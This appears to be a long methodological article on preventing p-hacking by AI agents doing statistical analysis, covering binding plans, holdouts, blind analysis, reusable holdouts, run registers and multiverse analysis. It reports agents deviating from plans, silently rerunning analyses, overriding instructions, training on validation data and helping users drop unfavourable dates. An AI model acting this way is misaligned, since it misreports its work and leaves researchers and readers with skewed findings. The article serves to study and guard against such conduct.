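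If an analyst follows a plan that leaves nothing to choose, the results cannot influence which test the analyst runs, so a valid test has its 5% false-positive rate again. Agents can write detailed plans quickly, but it is harder to show that a plan came before the results or that the agent followed it.

### What a plan has to settle

Here are two plans for the job-training trial. Both look like commitments, but only the second removes the analyst's choices.

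| What the plan must fix | Vague plan | Binding plan |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Whether the course improves people's position in the labour market | Average effect of winning a place on pay in the twelfth month after the lottery, among all applicants |
| Sample | Applicants, using the best available records | All 1,000 applicants, using tax records |
| Exclusions | Unsuitable cases | Only applicants missing from the tax register. Registered applicants with no pay count as earning zero |
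| Specification | Regression with appropriate controls | Linear regression of pay on winning a place, adjusted for age and for pay in the year before the lottery, with uncertainty calculated as if applicants are independent |
| Decision rule | Assess whether the results support a benefit | Conclude that the course raises pay if the estimate is positive and p ≤ 0.05. Otherwise report that the trial detected no increase |
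| Deviations | Adapt the analysis where necessary | If over 10% of applicants are missing from the register, use the questionnaire. Report any other change next to the planned result |

The vague plan allows at least three outcomes (pay, employment and hours), two sources of data, two ways to handle data on people who left the city, four sets of controls (age, previous pay, both or neither) and two ways to calculate uncertainty. That makes 96 specifications. An agent could run all of them in a few minutes, report the best one and truthfully say that it had followed the plan. The binding plan has one main test and one fallback, and the switch between them depends on how many applicants are in the tax register, not on the course's effect on their pay.

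Fixing only part of the plan is not enough to bind an agent. The agents that Bertran and colleagues tested all had the same estimand and still reached opposite conclusions. Agents also tend to leave gaps in their own plans. In the immigration experiment, Claude Code often omitted the decision rule from its plans and submitted many more estimates than they listed.

One practical check is to have several agents carry out the plan on simulated data before anyone opens the real data. If they get different numbers, the plan still leaves some choices open. The agents should run on different models, since copies of one model tend to make the same default choices.

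### Evidence from human research

Large heart trials in the United States became much less likely to report success around the time registration began. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 trials of drugs and supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the trial's main test, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had entered the primary outcome in a public registry before publication for all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones.

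Twelve of the 25 registered trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that if the investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, these later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin caution that they cannot conclude that registration was the cause. In their sample, every trial published before 2000 was unregistered and every later one was registered, so the comparison also reflects anything else that changed around then. They found little sign that a move away from placebo comparisons was responsible, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. But routine heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing and running the trials.

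The drop is just as steep without the trials in their list that measured intermediate outcomes, such as blood pressure or artery narrowing. Those trials were a possible explanation because they were more common in the earlier period, and a drug can usually change such outcomes more easily than it can prevent deaths. Among trials that measured events such as death, stroke or heart attack, about half of the earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

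Economics offers a better comparison, because its main registry lets researchers register a study with or without a pre-analysis plan. The registry does not check the quality of the plans. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) covers 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. Researchers had preregistered 83 of the studies, but only 44 of those had a pre-analysis plan.

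Brodeur and colleagues looked for p-hacking mainly by comparing how many results fell just above and just below the significance thresholds. Registration alone made no detectable difference, but studies with a pre-analysis plan showed less p-hacking, at least around the 5% threshold. This fits the difference between the two plans above, since a registry entry that says only "we will study labour-market outcomes" does not stop anyone from choosing among 96 specifications.

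The evidence for plans is still modest. Careful researchers may be more likely to write a plan and less likely to p-hack, in which case the plan itself might do little. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the association might not hold if journals made plans compulsory. Counting results near a threshold also misses the fast searches that agents often run. Brodeur and colleagues registered a plan for their study, but they call the study exploratory because they cannot prove they posted the plan before running any analysis.

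Someone also has to compare the plan with the published study. Brodeur and colleagues cite an audit by Franco and colleagues of survey experiments whose original designs were on public record. About 40% of the studies did not report all their experimental conditions, and about 70% did not report all their outcomes.

### Do agents carry out their plans?

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) makes planning a separate step. It contains 39 published claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tested on new data. By the teams' criteria, 20 of the claims replicated and 19 did not. For each claim, the agent reads the original paper and fills in a preregistration document with 30 graded fields on topics such as the hypothesis, data and method. It then runs the analysis, checks its logs against the plan and decides whether the claim replicated. Another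 model, GPT-4o, graded each plan by comparing it with the human team's.

| Model | Plan's match with the human plan (0–100) | Correct verdicts out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 83.8 | 26 |
| GPT-5 | 79.4 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.2 | 19 |

The best planner did not reach the most correct verdicts, although a difference of four in 39 could easily be due to chance. GPT-5-mini did about as well as it would have by giving the same verdict every time. Nguyen and colleagues name deviations from the plan as one source of wrong verdicts, along with misread results and small differences in the code.

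GPT-5 lost points on planning partly because it didn't inspect the data until it ran the analysis. Nguyen and colleagues consider this a different way to divide the work rather than a real failure. That is reasonable for a replication, where the original paper already fixes most of the choices and the benchmark fixes the significance threshold. In a new study, the agent would see the data while many choices were still open.

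The match score also measures similarity to one human plan, not whether a plan leaves room for choice. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) lists adherence to the plan among what ReplicatorBench evaluates, but the agent itself first compares the plan with the logs. A safeguard against selective reporting would need someone else to make that comparison.

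A clinical study shows more precisely where agents depart from a plan. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 public data on 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, and ran it 27 times. In nine runs, it only proposed research questions. In another nine, it received the outcomes of interest, wrote its own plan and carried it out. In the remaining nine, it received a fixed plan based on the original published study.

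The fixed plan prevented one error in most runs. When Claude wrote its own plan, seven of nine runs analysed 5,794 eyes for the first outcome instead of the correct 5,978, because the code used "less than" where it needed "less than or equal to" or made an equivalent mistake. With the fixed plan, seven of the eight runs that finished analysed the correct number.

But those eight runs also included the number of injections in the statistical model, even though the fixed plan explicitly ruled this out and explained why. In four of them, this made little difference to the main estimate, the rate at which eyes with better initial vision reached a good level of sight. In the other four, the estimate was 12% to 15% too low.

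The quality of Claude's own plans did not predict the quality of its code either. One of the two best plans excluded the injection count, but the code included it. The other specified how to measure vision, but the code used a different measure and crashed. Claude fixed the crash and reported the new results without mentioning the rerun. In one plan, Claude wrote that the injection count "may be used", which left the choice open, as the vague job-training plan does.

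These errors show that a reader can't assume an agent followed its plan. They are not evidence of specification search, because none of them looks like an attempt to get a better result. Repeating the run would not always expose the problem, since Wu and colleagues found the same mistakes in independent runs. They recommend comparing the model formula in the code with the plan, line by line.

A system can also score very well on planning without producing more reliable findings. *Agentic T-STROBE* (Xue, 2026) turns STROBE, a checklist for reporting observational studies, into requirements that an agent must meet before the study begins. The resulting plans scored 98.3% for completeness, compared with 68.3% for 300 peer-reviewed studies. The average stayed above 97% with each of four language models, while people working with AI without these requirements scored 63.1%. The requirements therefore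 seem to matter more for completeness than the choice of model.

These scores measure how much of the method a plan covers, not whether its choices are good or its conclusions true. A plan can fully describe an analysis that ignores an important difference between the groups. Xue also reports that the agent executing the statistics achieved more than 92% fidelity, but the remainder could include a step that decides the result. Xue presents the system as a way to make research complete and auditable, not to replace scientific judgement.

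### How an agent can have a plan and still select

Even if an agent follows its plan perfectly, the plan offers no protection if the user can choose among several plans after seeing the results. Suppose an agent writes ten different binding plans for the job-training trial. Picking one is harmless as long as nobody has seen any results. But if the user carries out all ten and publishes only the one that gave a significant result, the reader will still see a dated plan and an analysis that matches it exactly. If the course does nothing and the ten tests are independent, at least one will be significant at the 5% level about 40% of the time.

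Preregistration makes p-hacking harder but does not remove scientists' incentive to do it, as Maziarz points out in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*

One remedy is a registry that automatically records every plan before the agent gets the data. A reader who finds ten plans for the same trial can then require a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. This only works if users cannot get the data without registering, so the organisation that holds the data is best placed to run the registry. With public data, a user can try the analyses before registering a plan.

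When the data are public, the model may also have learned the results in training, and no time stamp can rule that out. Wu and colleagues asked Claude about the eye study in fresh sessions without files. It recalled the published number of eyes and the main estimate, but it got the variable names wrong and did not recall the original code. The errors in its analyses suggest that it computed its results instead of repeating the published ones.

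However, an agent can use what it remembers from training when it writes the plan. For instance, an agent that had learned which measure of immigration tends to give a negative effect could write a plan that favors the answer it prefers without looking at the data. Asking the model what it knows, as Wu and colleagues did, can reveal such knowledge but can't prove that the model lacks it. It is safer to use data collected after the model was trained.

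An agent may also open the data before it writes the plan, which can make the plan look better. When Nguyen and colleagues withheld the human teams' code, GPT-5 spent more time exploring the data first, and its plans scored higher. Checking which variables exist does little harm. But if the agent compares the earnings of people with and without a training place, it can write a detailed plan around the difference it has just seen.

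The researcher can prevent this by giving the agent only the codebook, which lists the variables and their meanings. The agent must also have no other way to get the data. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics (2026)* warns that a coding agent with internet access could download data the researcher has withheld. A plan written from a codebook will miss surprises, such as an outcome that is blank for half the participants, so it needs good rules for deviations.

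A separate agent can then carry out the plan, which keeps the planner away from the results. But in the eye study, Claude received someone else's plan and still put the excluded variable in the model. *CONFIRM* (2026), a system for brain-imaging research, restricts the agent more. The agent turns a question into a fixed-format plan, and the software checks that every required field is present. The software then computes a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that changes if anyone edits the plan, and locks the plan before anyone reads the outcome data. Ordinary code that does the same thing every time produces all the numbers.

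This design removes both the deviations that Wu and colleagues found and the chance to switch specifications after seeing a result. It works best where studies follow a similar pattern, because the format needs a field for every choice. The hash shows that nobody has changed this plan, but not whether the user made others.

Researchers also have to use such a feature for it to help. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes another brain-imaging platform that can seal a plan before a run. The paper demonstrates the full procedure, with fixed code and a sealed plan, on a public example. In the research cases it reports, agents did the analysis instead of fixed code, and at least two cases had no sealed plan. The platform reviewed one of these only afterwards and blocked the other because its sample was too small.

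### Experiments on the agents themselves

Researchers who study how AI agents behave have the same freedom to select results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that they should register their plans too. Another run of such an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, and the researcher can change the model, the wording of the prompt, the settings or the treatment of refusals each time.

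Vaccaro demonstrated this with anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. The experiment had 2,430 versions, one for every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers. On a scale where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could therefore report that language models share the human bias, lack it or have the opposite one, and could even pick three models that agree and present them as a check on one another.

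Researchers filling in Vaccaro's template give the exact version of each model, the full prompt, the settings, the rules for excluding responses, the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule. They also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. If a researcher tested fifteen prompts and registered the one that produced the effect, readers can take that into account. Researchers who want to test several models have to list them in advance and report all of them.

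Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need registration most, since cost no longer limits the search. This reply describes the problem convincingly, but it doesn't explain how to stop someone from running the experiment first and registering it later. The template requires a statement that data collection has not begun, but Vaccaro accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie.

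*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a way to check that a plan came before the final analysis. Researchers finish their procedure on current models, register it and then run the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. They can't have tried the analysis on that model beforehand because it was not yet available. The protection comes from committing to one setup before the model is released. A newer model alone is not enough, since four of the six models released after the registration still allowed at least one setup that gave a chosen result.

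This method suits research that uses a language model as a measuring tool, for example to label texts. It does not help with a fixed set of earnings records, because a new model would analyse the same data. For such records, the equivalent is to register the plan before the next round of data exists.

### The cost to exploration

Many people use agents because they do not yet know what to look for, and a binding plan rules out much of this exploration. In the employment trial, the single planned test of employment at twelve months detected a real effect in most datasets. If the scheme had only reduced debt, the same test would have been significant only about 5% of the time, and the team would have missed the effect on debt.

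A plan can allow a wider search by listing all nine outcomes at both follow-ups and applying the Bonferroni correction to the 18 tests. The correction lowers the chance of detecting the effect on employment from 79% to about 41%, so the team would need a larger trial to run this many tests and still get reliable results.

A binding plan can also commit an agent to a mistake. The original eye study did not adjust for patients who had both eyes in the data, and some of its models violated an assumption of the method. Claude generally reproduced these flaws without checking for them. When Wu and colleagues later told it to run such checks, it did in 17 of 18 runs. A plan should therefore require these checks and specify what to do if one fails.

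Vaccaro responds to the worry about exploration by separating exploration from testing. Researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the work as exploratory, and can then register a new study to test what they found. The new study, rather than the label, provides most of the protection. Researchers can also register a plan in stages, with rules such as "if fewer than 20% of answers are correct in the pilot, make the task easier". For the job-training course, the agent could search this year's applicant data freely and the city could register one test on next year's, but the city would have to wait a year to learn whether the finding holds.

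## What limits can be built into an agent's data access and tools?

A team that can't wait a year for new data can hide some of the data it already has. If the agent explores half of the records and cannot open the other half, the team can test the agent's findings on the hidden half instead of on next year's applicants. Telling the agent in the prompt to avoid those records is weak protection. Storing them where its tools cannot reach them is safer.

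Agents sometimes stray from written restrictions. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Minchul Shin of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia told Claude Code agents to improve the tuning of one forecasting method and not to combine it with others. The same instructions encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled, and one agent built a different combination method. Shin also allowed the agents to edit only one file. That rule is easier to enforce because a program can detect a change to any other file and reject the attempt.

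In their main experiments on machine-learning agents, Bertran and colleagues kept the validation examples out of the agent's workspace, so the agent could only submit a model to a separate program and get back a score. This limit prevents an agent from training on the examples, regardless of its prompt. In their other experiment, the agents that overfitted had access to the examples and often trained models on them.

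### Explore on one part, test on the other

Sample splitting applies this kind of limit to a statistical study. For the job-training trial, it would work like this:

1. A program divides the applicants at random, once, and stores one part (the holdout) out of the agent's reach. If applicants from the same training centre resemble one another, each centre goes entirely into one part.
2. The agent explores the other part as freely as it likes.
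3. The agent chooses one analysis and writes a script for it, including the decision rule. The software locks the script.
4. The software runs the script on the holdout once and publishes the result, whatever it is.

The holdout played no part in choosing the analysis, so a valid test on it has the usual 5% false-positive rate, even if the agent tried 300 specifications first. Luna's scripts from the employment trial had about the same false-positive rate on fresh data. The holdout estimate is also not exaggerated by picking the largest effect.

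Holding out data reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. If a test has 80% power on the full sample, the expected estimate is 2.80 standard errors from zero. Halving the sample makes the standard error √2 times larger, which reduces that distance to 1.98 standard errors. The threshold for significance is 1.96, so power falls to about 51%. A holdout with 70% of the sample has 65% power but leaves less data for exploration. With an even split, if the team tests only effects that were already significant in the exploration half, a real effect has about a 26% chance of passing both tests.

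Correcting for many tests also reduces power. In the employment trial, the Bonferroni correction for 18 tests would leave about 41% power. A single test on a holdout of half the participants would have about 50%, if the agent had picked the right outcome. It might pick the wrong one, since Luna sometimes led with an unaffected outcome even with all the data. Gunsilius and colleagues mention splitting as a possible solution but object that it restricts the agent's flexibility. This objection is strongest in small studies, where both halves may be too small to be useful.

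Shin's experiment shows what a holdout can detect. Three independent searches tried 661 scripts for combining forecasts of euro-area growth. Shin collected the holdout data, covering 2017 to 2025, only after the searches ended. In the table, scores below 1 mean smaller errors than those of a simple average of the forecasts.

| Search | Scripts tried | Relative error on search data | Relative error on holdout |
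|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

Every gain shrank on the holdout, and the third search's gain became a loss, although it had initially looked better than the first's. But the holdout had only 36 quarters of data, and neither remaining gain was statistically significant. Shin also warns that the model may have learned about the holdout period in training.

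Some systems for machine-learning research now apply the same rule. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) describes a system that stores held-out scores in an external record and excludes them from the agent's memory and later decisions. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) evaluates selections once, after the search has ended and they can no longer be changed. Its agents can also bring in outside data, and the software filters out any near-copies of the held-out molecules.

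When data are split, a user can still draw a new split after a disappointing result, or send ten locked scripts to the holdout and report only one, so the software has to fix the split and count the tests run on the holdout.

### Blind analysis

Blind analysis lets the agent work with the whole sample but hides the effect. In the job-training trial, the software could shuffle the column that records who won a place. The agent would still see real earnings, missing answers and outliers, and could use them to choose records, exclusions and controls, but any difference between the shuffled groups would be due to chance. Once the agent had finished its script, the software would lock it, restore the true column and run the script once. Because this final test would use the whole sample, it would keep its full 80% power.

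The software could instead add a secret amount to the earnings of everyone who won a place. The agent would then see the real groups, but an apparent gain of 140 euros could be a true gain of 40 euros or a loss. Either mask fails if the agent can find the original file. Shuffling also fails if another column reveals the groups, such as the number of course sessions each person attended.

Physicists combine blind analysis with injection tests, in which they add a known effect to artificial data and check that the analysis recovers it. An analyst could shuffle the group labels, add 100 euros to the earnings of one group, and check whether the script's estimates average about 100 euros over many shuffles. This catches errors in the code without revealing the real result.

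*HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on these two methods. An agent develops an analysis on one public dataset of simulated particle collisions. The software then freezes the code and runs it in isolation on hidden datasets with different true values, using 10 to 40 of them depending on the task. An agent that always reports the Higgs boson's known mass of 125 GeV will be wrong on a dataset where the mass is 115 GeV. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, reached 60% of the expert analyses' score on average, compared with 38% for GPT-6 Astra and 31% for Claude Opus 5.5. The score covers precision and several quality checks, so these figures don't show how much of the shortfall came from tuning to the public data.

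Real experiments have only one dataset, so physicists may reveal it in stages. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes a system in which agents first complete the analysis on simulated data, then run it on a random 10% of the real data in the region where the signal should appear. A person must approve the analysis before the agents run it on the full dataset. A test with 80% power on the full data has only about 14% power on a tenth of it, so the first look reveals only a little about the final answer, but the person can request changes after seeing it. The orchestrator that moves the analysis from stage to stage is also an agent, so the protection would be stronger if separate software held back the remaining 90%.

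Blind analysis stops an agent from choosing a specification because of the effect it produces. But an agent can't discover an unexpected effect while every effect is hidden, so the method suits a team that already knows its question. Selection can also still happen after the results are revealed, because a team that looks for errors only when the result is disappointing will keep the errors that favor the result it wanted.

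### Why a holdout wears out

An agent learns something about the particular records in a holdout each time it sees a result from them. If the agent uses that information to design its next analysis, the holdout is no longer independent of the analysis it is used to test.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated holdout reuse with 10,000 variables and a random label. They put 10,000 records in a training set and 10,000 in a holdout. The analyst kept variables that were at least slightly correlated with the label, in the same direction, in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training data. No method could have a true accuracy above 50%, but the measured accuracy on the holdout was over 63%.

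Each check against the holdout introduced only a small error, since the variables that passed had an average chance correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels. But all 500 errors were in the favourable direction, and together they were enough to produce an apparent accuracy of 63%.

The same paper proposes a *reusable holdout*, with an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst has the training data and may ask for any average, such as the share of a model's predictions that are correct. The algorithm then does the following:

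1. It calculates the average on both the training data and the holdout.
2. It compares the gap between them with a threshold, such as 0.04, plus a small random amount.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, it returns the holdout average with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
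5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose a model is right 62% of the time on the training data and 60% on the holdout. Thresholdout will probably return 62%. If the holdout figure is 54%, it will return something close to 54% and use up some of the budget. The noise keeps any single record from having much influence on the answer, so the analyst can't gradually learn the quirks of the sample. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. In a second simulation, where 20 variables did predict the label, the analyst still found a good model.

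The guarantee covers all the answers together. With a probability the user sets, such as 95%, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen distance of the true population average. The guarantee holds however the analyst picks the questions, provided that the records are independent draws from the population and the holdout is large enough. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them overfit.

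The required holdout size is a serious obstacle. Suppose an agent asks 100 questions with a budget of 10, and the user wants every answer to be within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The theorem's formula then requires about 55 million holdout records. Under a standard bound, using a fresh holdout for each question requires only about 1,700 records per question, or 170,000 in total. Dwork and colleagues note that the values the proof requires are not meant for direct use. Their simulations used lower settings, which prevented overfitting in those tests but are not covered by the proof. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) later derived other confidence bounds for Thresholdout's answers.

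Thresholdout also guarantees the accuracy of averages, not of p-values. An error of five percentage points in an employment rate would be nearly as large as the 6.2-point effect in the employment trial. The method therefore suits machine learning, where test sets and differences are large, better than a trial of 1,000 applicants.

### Telling the agent less

Newer methods for agents return even less information. In one experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the agent only whether each model had beaten its previous best, and limited it to 50 submissions and seven improvements. Under those limits, the feedback up to the seventh improvement can take only about 14 million different forms, and a statistical bound can cover all of them. With 5,000 validation examples, the bound puts the measured accuracy within 2.4 percentage points of the true accuracy at the first improvement and within 4.7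 points at the seventh.

The actual gaps between scores on validation and unseen data were at most 1.9 points. On all eight datasets, agents that couldn't see exact scores did at least as well on unseen data as agents that saw full scores, so the exact scores were apparently of little use.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar limit to agents that repeatedly modify an AI system and keep the changes that score better. A standard Bonferroni correction covers a fixed list of tests, but these agents design later changes in response to earlier results. Under the paper's method, REUSE, the agent learns only whether each change was accepted or rejected. REUSE divides the permitted error across every sequence of decisions that could have occurred, which makes each possible comparison a valid test.

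They tested it with a small language model that proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. The table shows 30 runs per method with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples. An accepted change counts as false if it did not improve the classifier on separate data.

| Rule for accepting changes | Accepted per run | False acceptances, all runs | True gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
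| Keep the best score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Bonferroni for all 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE gains much more than Bonferroni because it uses more of its error allowance early. In the first round, the allowance for each candidate is about 0.0016, fifty times the Bonferroni level, and it shrinks sharply as rounds and acceptances accumulate. But Bonferroni also had no false acceptances, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent's adaptation caused errors an ordinary correction would miss. Keeping the best score led to an equally good final classifier. Its false acceptances mainly made the record of which changes had helped unreliable, which matters if someone wants to publish those changes as findings.

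### Forcing the numbers through code

Limits on data access do not stop an agent from miscalculating or describing results badly. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that addresses these problems with restricted tools. The agent helps staff interpret A/B tests, which are randomised experiments that compare versions of a product.

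The agent chooses which procedures to run and in what order, but ordinary code calculates every quantity it reports. At first, the agent wrote its own Python to fetch results, which was slow and caused runtime errors. The developers then gave it command-line tools with fixed options. The tools reject requests for dates outside the experiment and skip dates that the platform has excluded. The agent can still write Python for unusual analyses.

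A program also checks formal reports, and issues one only if every required section has content and every table and figure links to output from an approved tool. If anything is missing, the agent has to repair the report. When the developers repeated the same prompt, this process produced more similar sections than free-form writing did, but the comparison did not measure accuracy.

Quality fell where the developers could not enforce such rules. They connected the agent to a question-and-answer forum, where its replies had no template and no results to link to, and a language model judged its answers correct noticeably less often. Daley and colleagues consider this the clearest evidence that the output rules work. It is suggestive, but forum questions may be harder, and the paper gives no figures for the drop. They also warn that the agent may fail to load the instructions for a task. This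 failure is hard to measure and, unlike a malformed request to a tool, causes no visible error.

The restrictions did not prevent p-hacking. In several sessions, the agent recommended techniques such as removing readings from unfavourable days. Some users asked for this kind of help. One asked whether any seven-day period gave a significant result. Another said the result would be significant without a certain date, and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove it. The agent occasionally complied with such requests, much as the agents tested by Asher and colleagues did once a request sounded legitimate.

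Correct code does not prevent this, because the user or the agent still chooses the dates. Suppose a two-week test has no true effect and all days are independent and equally noisy. Dropping the worst day raises the chance of a significant benefit from 2.5% to about 6%, and dropping the two worst days raises it to about 12%. Searching for a good week also produces false positives. The four separate weeks in a four-week test give a 19% chance of at least one significant difference, and including overlapping seven-day periods raises that chance further.

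Meta now audits completed sessions for such searches. Its staff may look anywhere when debugging, but should base launch decisions on the metrics, success criteria and duration they set before the experiment. Software could enforce part of this rule by accepting only the registered dates and metrics for a launch report, while leaving the debugging tools unrestricted.

### Counting and limiting the runs

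Three further limits deal with what happens between the agent's analyses and the published report.

| Limit | Selection it stops | Selection it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only register of all runs | Hiding unfavourable runs | Choosing a favourable run when nobody checks the register |
| Template that requires every listed estimate | Omitting listed estimates | Searching among unlisted analyses, or favourable wording |
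| Cap on re-runs | Repeating the agent until it gives the desired report | Searching within a permitted run |

An append-only register accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. The software should create an entry before the agent receives the data, then add the prompt, model version, code and result. Runs that crash or that the user stops early need entries too, since a user may stop a run because it is going badly. The register has to be outside the agent's workspace so that the agent can't edit it.

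The register also has to cover every search, as Shin's report did. A complete log of only the second search would have shown a method that beat the simple average by 19% on the holdout, but not that the third search had failed.

A template for the employment trial could require all nine outcomes at both follow-ups, with code filling in the 18 estimates. This would stop an agent from leading with the best estimate and leaving out the rest. The agent could still put a favourable subgroup in the discussion, so the template should mark any extra analysis as exploratory. Code should also apply the decision rule, because Claude Code's written verdict still changed with the instructions when Alizadeh and colleagues required agents to submit all their estimates.

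A separate safeguard is to check where a paper's numbers came from. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes research in which AI agents wrote experiment code and drafted analyses. An automated gate checked every number in the paper against logged files. The researchers also tested each analysis script on cases with known answers before using it on the results. Like the ledger in Maier's project, the gate catches invented numbers but not estimates that the paper leaves out.

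A cap on re-runs makes it harder to get a favourable report by running the agent repeatedly. If 30% of runs favour the course, the chance of at least one favourable report is 83% with five runs and 51% with two. A limit of one run is crude because crashes and bugs sometimes make another run necessary, and a single report can't show how much the agent's answers vary. It would be better to fix the number of runs in advance, say at five, and require the user to report all five. The cap should apply to the dataset and the whole team, or a user could get around it by rewording the question or borrowing a colleague's account.

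None of these three limits affects a user who has a copy of the data. The user can privately run another agent until it finds a favourable specification, then ask the official agent to run only that analysis. The register will show one run, the template will be complete and the cap will not be reached. To prevent this, the data holder can keep the records on its own server and let users send in code but not take records out. If it has to release some of the data, it can keep a holdout on the server, because a user can't tune the analysis to the withheld records by searching the released ones.

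## Does running every reasonable specification solve the problem?

Plans, holdouts and re-run caps are meant to control how an agent arrives at the one analysis it reports. In a *multiverse analysis*, the researcher instead runs every specification that seems reasonable and shows all the results, so the agent doesn't choose which one to report. Computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2026), in *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, thinks it is already trivially easy to have an agent build one from a published paper. The hard part is deciding which specifications to include and what the results mean.

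### From a list of choices to a grid

Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, demonstrated the method on two psychology studies. The original studies reported that women's religiosity and political attitudes vary with their fertility over the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The reanalysis had four steps:

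1. List the choices that turn raw answers into data. There were five: which days count as fertile, how to estimate the date of the next period, who counts as single, and two rules for excluding participants. Where possible, the alternatives came from the original team's own publications.
2. Cross the options. The first study allowed 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations.
3. Remove combinations that contradict themselves. Sixty used one measure of cycle length to exclude women and another to date the next period, so 120 remained.
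4. Run the original test on every remaining version of the data and display all the p-values.

In the first study, the original analysis gave a significant result for religiosity (p = 0.012), but only 7 of the 120 specifications did. In the second study, between 42% and 57% of the 210 valid specifications gave significant results for each of religiosity, social attitudes, voting and donations, so whether these results were significant depended on the analyst's choices.

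The display also shows which choices matter. For social attitudes, the result depended largely on how the analyst classified women "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect was nearly always significant if they counted as single and not significant if they counted as in a relationship. A clearer question would remove this choice and reduce the two sets to 40 and 70 specifications. Steegen and colleagues point out that preregistration would not solve this problem, because a plan that fixes one option doesn't show what the others would have given.

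### Why "18 of 24 agree" is not a p-value

A small grid for the job-training trial could look like this:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Outcome after a year | Employment, weekly hours or monthly pay |
| Sample | All applicants, or only those still living in the city |
| Controls | None, age, previous pay, or both |

This gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 specifications. If the city had recorded hours only for current residents, four of them would be impossible, leaving 20.

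Suppose that 18 of the 24 estimates favour the course. If the course did nothing and each estimate were an independent coin toss, 18 or more would favour it only 1.1% of the time. But the estimates are far from independent. Changing the controls or dropping a few people makes little difference in a randomised trial, so suppose that the eight estimates for each outcome always have the same sign. Then at least 18 can favour the course only if the estimates for all three outcomes do. If the estimates for the three outcomes have correlations of 0.5 with one another, this happens 25% of the time when the course has no effect.

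Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, found a way to calculate the right probability for real data. They sort the estimates from lowest to highest and plot them as a curve, with the choices behind each estimate shown underneath. They then test the curve as a whole:

1. Summarise the curve in one number, such as the median estimate or the count of estimates that favour the hypothesis.
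2. Shuffle the column that records who received the treatment, which turns the dataset into null data.
3. Run every specification on the shuffled data and calculate the same number.
4. Repeat this, for example, 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets that give a number at least as extreme as the real one.

They tried this on a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, and on two findings from an experiment that sent employers fictitious CVs.

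| Finding | Estimates with the predicted sign | Significant estimates with that sign | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) |
| Applicants with distinctively Black names get fewer calls | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) | 3.1 points fewer (p < 0.002) |
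| A better CV helps these applicants less | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.162) | 2.0 points less benefit (p = 0.030) |

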